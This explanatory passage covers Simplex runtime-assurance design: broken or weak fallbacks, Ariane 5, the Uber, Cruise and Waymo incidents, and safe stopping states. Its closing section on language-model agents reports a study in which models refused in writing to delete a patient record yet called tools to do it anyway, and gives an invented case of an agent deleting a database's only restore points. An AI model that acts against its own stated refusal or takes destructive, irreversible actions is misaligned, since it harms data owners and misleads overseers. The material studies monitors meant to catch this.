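The drawback of a dwell time is that every false alarm keeps the fallback in charge for its full length. At 40 false alarms an hour, a 12.45-second dwell time would keep the fallback in charge for more than eight minutes of each hour when there was no danger.

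## Fallbacks that are broken, too weak or blocked

A takeover can happen on time and still fail because the fallback does not work. The fallback's computer may have crashed along with the complex controller's, the brakes may be too weak for the road, or somebody may have switched the fallback off. These failures violate the safety argument's fourth and fifth assumptions, that the switch takes effect and that the fallback works from the state it inherits.

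### One fault that stops both controllers

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event or error disables several components that engineers had counted as separate. In a Simplex system, the most direct cause is a shared computer. Several early designs ran the complex controller, the monitor and the fallback as programs on one processor, under one operating system. In these designs, the monitor and fallback can replace a bad command from the complex controller, but if the complex controller crashes the operating system, they stop too, even if engineers have proved the fallback's control law correct.

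In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) ran the fallback and the monitor on dedicated hardware and left the complex controller on the ordinary processor with its operating system. If the processor crashes, the monitor handles it like any other missing or dangerous command, and the plant receives the fallback's command instead. The design withstood faults they injected into the control software and operating system of an inverted pendulum, and they also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker. In an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) verified the monitor's logic with a model checker, a program that searches every state of a design for violations. He then generated the circuit description from the verified logic.

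Running the fallback on a separate unit may add little to the reaction delay. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype that detects a failed unit, starts the fallback on a second one and restores the controller's stored values within 5 ms. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 cm in that time. The prototype restored only 256 bits, so a controller with more stored values could take longer.

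Designers can avoid the cost of a second computer by running the main and backup controllers in separate parts of one. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone whose processor runs two isolated environments, one for normal functions and one with only the software needed to fly. The drone keeps flying when a cyberattack kills the normal flight controller. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) warn in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, however, that the cores of most commercial processors share too much hardware for strong isolation. A fault in a core with the highest privileges can change the power or clock settings of the whole chip.

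Jagtap and colleagues propose restarting the computer when the monitor or the fallback fails to run. In every control cycle, a small verified program checks that both have run. If either has not, the program stops resetting a hardware timer, which reboots the computer from read-only storage when it runs out. The actuators hold their last command during the reboot, so the monitor may approve a command only if the plant would stay safe while holding it for one cycle plus a whole restart, and still be recoverable afterward.

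Suppose a restart in the car takes 2 seconds. If the complex controller proposes holding 20 m/s, the monitor must allow for 2.1 seconds at that speed, or 42 m, before braking begins. It can approve the command only from 75.3 m or more, whereas an ordinary Simplex monitor with no delay could approve it from 35.3 m. A car that is already braking can safely hold its brake command until it stops, but a pendulum cannot balance for long on a fixed command. Jagtap and colleagues note that a longer restart shrinks the set of states from which their fallback works, and that this set is empty for some plants.

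Their guarantee holds only if the hardware is reliable, faults in the operating system can stop the trusted programs' output but never alter it, and no such fault occurs for a short period after each reboot. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom, injecting faults into the applications and the operating system.

| Where the fallback runs | Complex controller crashes | Operating system crashes | Processor fails |
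|---|---|---|---|
| Same processor, same operating system | Works | Stops | Stops |
| Same processor, isolated environment | Works | Works if the fault stays on the other side | Stops |
| Same processor, full restart | Works | Works after the restart | Stops |
| Dedicated hardware | Works | Works | Works |

None of these arrangements helps if both sides contain the same design error.

### Why Ariane 5's backup failed first

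On 4 June 1996, on its first flight, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The units had fully separate but identical hardware and ran identical software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over immediately.

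Both units were still running a function that aligned their sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the function let the team resume an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, but the project kept the function so that the two rockets would have software in common. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal speed much faster. One of the function's results depended on that speed and grew too large to convert to a 16-bit number, which caused an error.

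The specification required each unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason within 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, but they protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

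The Board blames a culture that addressed only random hardware failures. When a component wears out in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and use the other. But a design error is present in every copy, and identical inputs trigger it in all of them at once, so the shutdown rule switched off two units that were, in the Board's words, "still healthy". The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. According to the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the corrected unit would no longer shut down its processor when it detected a fault.

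A Simplex fallback is deliberately different from the complex controller, which protects it from design faults the two would otherwise share. *Synergistic Simplex (2026)* argues for such differences in systems with learned components, where copies often share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Two neural networks with the same architecture and training data are likely to miss many of the same pedestrians. Different algorithms can still share a specification, though. If that specification omits rain, both controllers may fail on a wet road.

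### A fallback that works but lacks the force

With a half-second reaction delay, the car needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road, where it brakes at 6 m/s². Suppose the monitor switches to the fallback exactly that far from the wall, but the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s². The car covers 10 m during the delay, which leaves 33.3 m for braking, so it hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 33.3), or 14.1 m/s, with half of its original kinetic energy. This happens even though the monitor measured the distance and speed correctly and switched when the designers intended, and the fallback commanded full braking.

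From 20 m/s, the car needs 76.7 m to stop safely on the wet road. With only 43.3 m available, it could go no faster than 14.7 m/s. A monitor that always assumes the weakest braking would limit the car to that speed on dry roads too.

Auto GCAS has a similar limit, because its fallback is a single pull at 5 g. If damage limited an F-16 to 3 g, its net upward acceleration would fall from about 4 g to 2 g, and it would need roughly twice the height to pull out of the same dive.

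In *RSimplex*, Wang and colleagues add a second trigger for the fallback, to handle changes in the plant. An uncertainty monitor continuously estimates the difference between the plant's behaviour and the model. The fallback takes over when the state is about to leave the safe region, as usual, or when this estimate exceeds a threshold. The fallback is an adaptive controller that compensates for the difference, and Wang and colleagues prove that it keeps the plant within a known distance of an ideal model. Their example is a pendulum on a cart whose damaged wheels add friction.

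The proof assumes known limits on the size of the change and a minimum time between failures, and it excludes sensor and actuator failures. It also treats each change as an added influence that depends on the state and time but not on the command. A wet road halves the effect of the braking command, which the model doesn't cover. No adaptive controller could recover the lost braking if the tyres already grip as hard as they can.

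Al-Eryani tested a fallback by overloading a simulated mobile network whose safety rule limits the load on its cells. The attacker uses their own real phones to create real traffic in one cell, so the monitor's measurements are accurate. The design kept the network safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period. It failed at 5 because the fallback could not keep up with the traffic, although the monitor triggered the takeover correctly. Al-Eryani reports no results between these loads, so the limit could lie anywhere from 2 to 5.

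Switching earlier would have saved the car on the wet road, but it may not save an overloaded network. If each period a fallback can clear three extra sessions and five arrive, the backlog grows by two per period for as long as the attack lasts. An earlier takeover only delays the moment when the network becomes unsafe. At that load the recoverable set is empty, and the network needs more capacity or a fallback that can refuse traffic.

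### Fallbacks that designers held back

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, was not a Simplex design, but it had three possible fallbacks: hard braking by Uber's system, Volvo's own automatic braking, and a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

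| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | about 20 m/s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | The software predicts that a bicycle will be in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | An alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
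| 0.02 | 17.4 m/s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. When it finally recognised the emergency, a feature named action suppression held back the brakes for one second. During that second the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

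Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. The delay also slowed the car's reaction by one second in every real emergency.

After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. It limited its braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The collision was 0.2 seconds away and the system could no longer avoid it, so it only began to slow down gently.

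Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act and then slowed the car at that rate, it would have struck Herzberg at about 6 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s, with 13% of the energy. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how much more severe a crash can be when the software brakes only to avoid a collision and never to soften one.

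Volvo's braking system deactivated whenever Uber's system was driving. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Volvo's radars might have interfered with Uber's sensors. The operator was the only fallback left, and she was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its test cars. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to use.

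After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid the collision.

### The probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective system does not work when needed. For a fallback that rarely acts, hidden faults can account for much of this probability. For example, a broken relay between the fallback and the brakes may go unnoticed until a test or an emergency.

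Suppose such faults occur at a constant rate λ and engineers test the fallback at intervals of T, repairing it at once if it has failed. The chance of a fault somewhere in the interval is about λT. On average, a fault arises halfway through and stays hidden for the other half, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

With λ = 0.00001 per hour, the result is 0.044 for yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) and 0.0037 for monthly tests. Industrial standards grade protective systems in bands a factor of ten wide, and monthly testing moves this fallback up one band.

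The calculation assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test finds only 90% of them, because it checks the electronics but never applies the full force of the brakes. If the rest are found only in a complete overhaul every ten years, the 10% that the monthly test misses contribute 0.000001 × 87,600/2, or 0.044, and monthly testing is hardly better than one thorough test a year.

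If the fallback takes over several times an hour, a hidden fault makes the next takeover fail, so failed takeovers occur about as often as faults, once per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) in this example. If dangers arise once a year and engineers test the fallback monthly, a takeover fails about once in 270 years. The frequently used fallback is far more reliable per takeover, but it fails more often per year because each fault causes a failed takeover before engineers can find it.

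A single cause can disable two fallback computers, just as it can disable two monitors. With monthly tests and independent faults, the chance that both computers are broken is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00002, where λ is each computer's fault rate and T is the time between tests. If a tenth of all faults are shared, for example because of a power failure, the shared faults add 0.00037, about 20 times the chance from independent faults.

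Other causes can outweigh hardware faults. The following numbers are hypothetical, apart from the result for monthly tests.

| Cause | Chance that it defeats a takeover |
|---|---|
| Hidden fault, with thorough monthly tests | 0.0037 |
| Operators switch the fallback off for 1% of running time | 0.01 |
| Road is wet 5% of the time, and the margin assumes a dry one | 0.05 |

The last two figures assume that dangers are no more common when the fallback is off or the road is wet, but rain probably causes more of them. All three figures are far above 0.0001, the chance of a takeover going wrong in the earlier example of monitor errors. If that chance were 0.05, the example's two dangers and four false alarms an hour would give an upper bound of about 30% on the chance that a takeover goes wrong in any given hour.

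### What simplicity buys

Testing a fallback regularly does not remove errors in its design. Sha's 2001 article gives a simple model of these errors, built on three assumptions: complexity breeds bugs, some bugs are harder to find than others, and budgets are finite. If C is a program's complexity and E is the effort that engineers spend on making it correct, the probability that it works throughout a mission of fixed length is

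R = e^(−C/E),

with suitable units for C and E. Doubling the complexity therefore requires double the effort for the same reliability.

With an effort budget of 10 and a program of complexity 1, a single version that receives the whole budget fails in 9.5% of missions. If engineers instead split the budget equally among three versions and use majority voting, each version gets an effort of 3.3 and fails in 26% of missions. Even if the three fail independently, the majority is wrong in 17% of missions. In this model, three versions beat one only when the single version would succeed in more than about 95.5% of missions.

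Now suppose engineers spend 5 units of effort on the complex controller and 5 on a fallback with a tenth of its complexity. The complex controller fails in 18% of missions, and the fallback would fail in 2%. If the monitor and switch always work, the system fails only when both controllers do. That happens in 0.36% of missions if their failures are independent, and in at most 2%, the fallback's own failure rate, if they are not. The advantage over a single version therefore doesn't depend on independence. However, the formula is an assumption about how effort affects reliability, and Sha's argument depends more on its shape than on particular values.

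In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson examined how far independence fails in practice. Students at two American universities, working without cooperating, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random test cases.

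Six versions never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In two cases, eight versions failed together. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

The result comes from one problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to other software. Diversity still helped when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes, and the majority failed much less often than a single version did on average. But the experiment shows that two failure rates can't be multiplied to get the chance that both programs fail merely because separate teams wrote them.

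Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply that avoids this problem, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Instead of asking how often the simple channel fails, they ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. The complex channel, A, is too complicated to be free of faults, but testing can measure how often it fails. The simple channel, B, may be so simple that engineers have good reason to believe it is perfect. In a Simplex system, A is the complex controller, and B is the monitor and fallback together. Then

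P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on the demand) × P(B is imperfect).

If B is perfect, the system is safe whatever A does. If B is imperfect, the bound assumes the worst case, in which B fails on every demand where A fails. Both channels can therefore fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. These two events can be independent, whereas failures of the two channels cannot, because a difficult input makes both more likely to fail. The input has no effect on whether B contains a fault, which was settled when engineers built it.

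If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 300,000 representative demands without a failure.

The multiplication is valid for the true values of the two probabilities, which nobody knows. Engineers have only estimates, and the doubts about them can be linked. If the specification forgot about rain, A fails more often than the tests showed, and B is certainly imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that engineers assign a probability C to such shared errors and assume that both channels then fail. If P_A and P_B are the estimates for the remaining cases, the bound becomes

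C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

With C at 1 in 10,000, the example's bound rises from 0.00001 to 0.00011, and nearly all of it comes from the shared error. Simplifying the fallback or testing the complex controller for longer would then barely improve the bound. Engineers would gain more by checking the specification, for example whether it describes the conditions the system will meet, which nobody checked for Ariane 5.

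## Whether the fallback ends in a safe state

A fallback can take over in time, with working brakes, and still leave the plant somewhere dangerous. This violates the last assumption of the safety argument, that the terminal set stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that designers often use their knowledge of the plant to choose this set, for example a safe place for a car to stop. They also mention work in which the set is not forward invariant, so the guarantee holds only for a finite time. Many terminal sets that look permanently safe also turn out to be safe only for a finite time once the model includes energy, weather and traffic.

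A hovering drone stays safe forever in a model that includes only its position and speed. If the model also includes the battery, and the battery has ten minutes of charge, the hover is safe for ten minutes. In a terminal set that lasts, the drone is on the ground, so the monitor must act while the drone can still reach a landing site. At 10 m/s, a site 3 km away takes five minutes to reach. A drone that first hovers for six minutes while it waits for instructions has only four minutes of charge left and cannot reach it.

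Wind can end the hover sooner. A drone with a top airspeed of 12 m/s holds its position in a 10 m/s wind, but in a 15 m/s wind it drifts at 3 m/s or more and crosses a boundary 30 m away within ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues point out that many terminal sets have no volume because they consist of exact positions or orbits, so even the slightest disturbance moves the plant out of them. They recommend a fallback that brings the plant back into the set.

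The main danger to a stopped car is other drivers. Suppose a car has stopped in its lane just after a bend, and drivers behind first see it from 50 m away. A driver at 20 m/s who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 m before braking. The remaining 20 m is too short to stop in when braking at 6 m/s², and the driver hits the stopped car at 12.6 m/s.

This danger grows with time. If one passing driver in 100,000 fails to avoid the stopped car and 1,000 pass every hour, the chance of a crash is about 1% after one hour and nearly 8% after eight. If moving the car to the side of the road carries a one-time crash risk of 1 in 10,000, moving is safer when the car would otherwise stand in the lane for more than 36 seconds, the time in which ten drivers pass. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a designer cannot judge whether a stop is safe without knowing how long it will last.

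### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the terminal set is officially called the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

J3016's "minimal risk condition" need not have minimal risk, and the standard disclaims any safety scope, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A car stopped on a railway crossing is stable and stopped, as the definition requires, but a train could still hit it.

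UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane-keeping, allows a car to end its minimal risk manoeuvre stopped in its own lane with its hazard lights on. The car is meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s², so a stop from 20 m/s takes at least five seconds and 50 m. This braking limit reduces the danger to following drivers while the car slows, but not once it has stopped in the lane.

The UN's vehicle standards forum then adopted rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe enough, so they have to justify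 the states in which their vehicles stop.

The text published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle. The final amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, numbered the regulation 185 and changed its fallback requirements. The regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late December 2026, because the 1958 agreement that governs such regulations gives countries six months after notification to object. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the new rules the beginning of a framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

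### A car that left a safe stop

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 8.3 m/s, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s.

Cruise (2024) released the investigation it had commissioned, with a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car behaved as programmed, based on false information about where the pedestrian was.

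After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software used the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was low in front of the bumper, where the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a pull-over instead of an emergency stop.

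The car was already in the outermost lane, so the pull-over should have required no movement. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop.

A much cruder check stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made the wheels turn by different amounts, which the software treated as a fault in the car. It never identified the person underneath. Koopman cites the investigation's estimate that the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

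In Simplex terms, the car left one terminal set to reach another. Standing still exposed the car and the pedestrian to the traffic behind. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, which the software could not reliably check. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath, is known. He suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic in earlier incidents encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly.

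In the example of the car stopped in its lane, waiting 36 seconds for a person to check the cameras carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance that someone the car has just hit is still underneath it, moving immediately is about 100 times as dangerous.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise states that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in this collision.

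Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% if they happen once every 10 million miles and about 5% if they happen once every 100 million, so the accident suggests that the true rate is closer to one per 10 million.

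### Waiting for an answer that comes late

On 20 December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco, though they had not hit anything. A substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm their decision.

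Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for a reply. Fortune describes some cars stopping before the junction with their hazard lights on, and others stopping in the middle of it, where drivers had to swerve around them.

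Here the fallback was to stop and ask a person. This is reasonable if the reply comes within seconds, but if it takes minutes, a car stopped in a junction becomes an obstacle.

Part of the cause remains unclear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks and describes the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that has lost its connection.

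Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It is also revising its emergency plans and the confirmation procedure it introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo does not say how many cars stopped or for how long, so outsiders have no baseline for judging the changes.

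### When many systems fall back at once

Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios. The table shows how a backlog could grow in a fleet of that size if 50 remote staff each need 30 seconds per request. The staffing and timing figures are invented, and the calculation ignores random bunching of requests.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
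|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17 | 8 | 30 seconds |
| 12 minutes | 80 | 40 | 30 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 100 | 400 | 4 minutes |

The staff can answer at most 100 requests a minute. Below that limit, if cars send requests five times as often, five times as many cars are stopped. Above it, doubling how often cars send requests leaves ten times as many stopped. A fleet just past the limit can therefore recover quickly if each car sends requests less often, and information about a power cut should make cars do so.

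Two cars' states may also be recoverable separately but not together. Suppose both cars have a fault on a motorway, and each plans to pull into the same gap on the hard shoulder. Each car's rollout is valid if the other drives on, but they cannot both use the gap. Mehmood and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated aircraft by having one monitor check all the plans together. A taxi company could reserve a parking space for each car, but the reservations would depend on the communication link that may have failed.

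Finally, stuck cars need people to recover them, and few people are available in an emergency. If 1,000 cars each got stuck independently once in 1,000 hours, a company would have to recover one car an hour on average. But a power cut can strand hundreds within minutes, on streets that are already congested. Axios warns that after an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had already interfered with responders many times before the October collision.

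### The case for stopping

Stopping is still usually sensible. Braking from 20 to 10 m/s removes three quarters of a car's kinetic energy, and a stationary car cannot run into anyone. The Cruise case supports this, because the worst of the avoidable harm came from the car moving again after it had stopped, and its second stop cut the dragging short. Waymo's account of the power cut describes congestion and delays but does not mention injuries.

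These figures do not compare stopping with driving on. That comparison would require counts of crashes into stopped automated cars, delays to ambulances, and crashes that the stops prevented. Waymo cites over 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety, but that record covers all its driving, not the stops alone.

Most of the benefit of stopping comes in the first seconds, while the danger grows with every vehicle that has to get past the stopped car. This favours stopping first, then moving to a better place once the car or a person has confirmed that the way is clear, with a plan in case nobody replies.

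### Ranked fallbacks and reduced service

Designers can give a car several fallbacks and let the monitor choose the best one that would succeed from the present state.

| Fallback | What it needs | What can end its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly to a depot or exit | Steering, brakes, some working sensors and a second computer | Another fault on the way |
| Park in a free space nearby | The same for a shorter time, and a space | Another vehicle takes the space first |
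| Stop at the edge of the road | Steering, brakes and a clear path | Passing traffic |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Traffic from behind |

When fallback options are ranked, those near the top leave the car in a better place but need more to go right. Cruise's car ranked its options this way and chose badly because its information was wrong. A safer rule would let the car move only if it has positive evidence that moving is safe, including, after a collision, evidence that the space underneath it is clear. Otherwise, the car would stay put. Even this rule needs exceptions, since a car should not wait on a railway crossing or beside a fire.

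The first row requires a fail-operational design, one that keeps providing reduced service after a fault instead of shutting down. Suppose a fault cuts a car's forward vision to 20 m. With a half-second reaction delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car can still stop for stationary obstacles if it drives at no more than about 12.8 m/s. At that speed, it would reach an exit 2 km away in just over two and a half minutes.

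If the remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a second fault during that drive is about 4 in a million, compared with a risk of 100 in a million from standing in the lane for 36 seconds in the earlier example. Driving on is therefore much safer, unless the first fault makes a second more likely, as when water has leaked into both computers.

The drawback is the cost of duplicate brakes, steering, power supplies and computers. Two computers may not be enough, because a difference between their outputs doesn't show which one is wrong. The car then needs a third computer, or computers that can each detect their own faults. If the car has a human driver, designers can save some of this cost by having the driver take over, but only where the driver has the several seconds a takeover requires.

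### Planning the stop before it is needed

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed fail-safe trajectory planning, in which a car always has a checked way out of its present situation. In every planning cycle, the method does the following:

1. It computes all the positions that other road users could reach without breaking the traffic rules.
2. It takes the next part of the car's intended path and searches for a continuation that avoids all those positions and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
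3. If it finds one, the car drives the next part of the intended path. If not, the car follows the fail-safe continuation from the previous cycle.

Suppose the car is following a lorry and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The lorry could brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 m. With a half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, the car needs 43.3 m, so it must stay at least 18.3 m behind. If the intended path would bring it to within 15 m, braking could not prevent a collision in the worst case. The car rejects that path unless it can avoid the lorry by steering.

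The induction is the same as for the stored plans of Black-Box Simplex. The main addition is the assumption about traffic rules. Without it, the method would hardly ever find a continuation, because any oncoming driver could swerve across the road, and a car on an ordinary street has no path that is safe against every such swerve.

The assumption also means the method guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident as long as others obey the rules. The Nissan driver did not obey them, and the pedestrian had entered the crossing against a red light, so the method would not have predicted that she would land in front of the taxi. A standstill is also safe only if the drivers behind can stop in time, as traffic rules require. A driver who comes round the bend too fast can still hit the stopped car, even though that driver would be at fault.

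### Keeping the rest of the trip possible

A command can be safe at every moment and still make the trip fail, for example by using so much fuel that the car cannot reach its destination. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks both safety and whether the trip can still succeed. It simulates a proposed command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel allowance. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

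Researchers tested the new monitor in a motorway simulator by inserting faults into the planner's commands, with 108 runs per method. Cars with no protection completed 44% of their missions, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did no better. The new monitor raised the figure to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered restricted areas from 31% to 15%. Mission completion was 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead, with almost no further gain at eight steps.

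The false alarms are harder to judge. In runs without inserted faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. The rate varied with how far ahead the monitor looked, but showed no steady trend. The mission success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the monitor. The fallback took over in all 30 but did not prevent the failures. In 24 of them, the car also failed on driving safety, and 21 involved dense traffic. They conclude that most of these failures happened because the fallback was too weak, and that future systems need stronger recovery and the ability to replan the mission.

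This happens partly because the monitor simulates what would happen if the car carried out the planner's command, but not what would happen if the fallback replaced it. It can therefore reject a bad command and substitute a slowdown that uses up the remaining allowance or leaves the car boxed in by traffic. To preserve the mission, the monitor would have to simulate the fallback too, and accept a command only if the fallback could still bring the car to a place where the trip can resume.

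## Fallbacks for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that read files, run commands or send messages. Several 2026 proposals put a monitor between the model's proposed call and its execution, which gives the agent the basic structure of a Simplex system. The model is the complex controller, and the plant is whatever the tools can change, such as a database or a cloud account. The parts that make a Simplex guarantee provable are harder to find in these agents.

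The monitor has to check the tool calls, because what a model writes is a poor guide to what it does. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models tools for handling files and running code, and asked them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in writing, but four of those six then called tools anyway. In one recorded run, the model read the file several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The study counted any tool call as a failure, even reading the file, and its table covers one run per model. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now. The results are weak evidence of how often current agents behave this way, but they show that a model can still call tools after refusing in writing.

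Yu and colleagues propose a supervision layer modelled on Simplex. It compares each call with the agent's earlier refusals, tracks whether the agent is making progress, and can end the run. They tested it only by replaying recorded failures, and it flagged every unsafe call before the call changed anything. The check reused logic from the software that had scored those runs, so its success is only weak evidence that it would work on new runs.

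### What is missing

For the car, distance and speed are enough to predict the next state. An agent's state includes the contents of every file it can reach and what other people are doing with those files, and nobody has an equation for how this state changes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields need known safety dynamics, which are not available in the environments where language-model agents work.

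*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent that has to free disk space. The agent finds a nearly full backup volume with a folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents. But the folder held the production database's only restore points. The command was well formed, and the agent had permission to run it.

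The database is intact after the deletion, so the rule "lose no customer data" still holds, but the next disk failure would destroy the data permanently. The agent has left the recoverable set while staying in the constraint set, like the car that is 30 m from the wall but moving at 20 m/s. To prevent this, the monitor would need information about what the folder was for.

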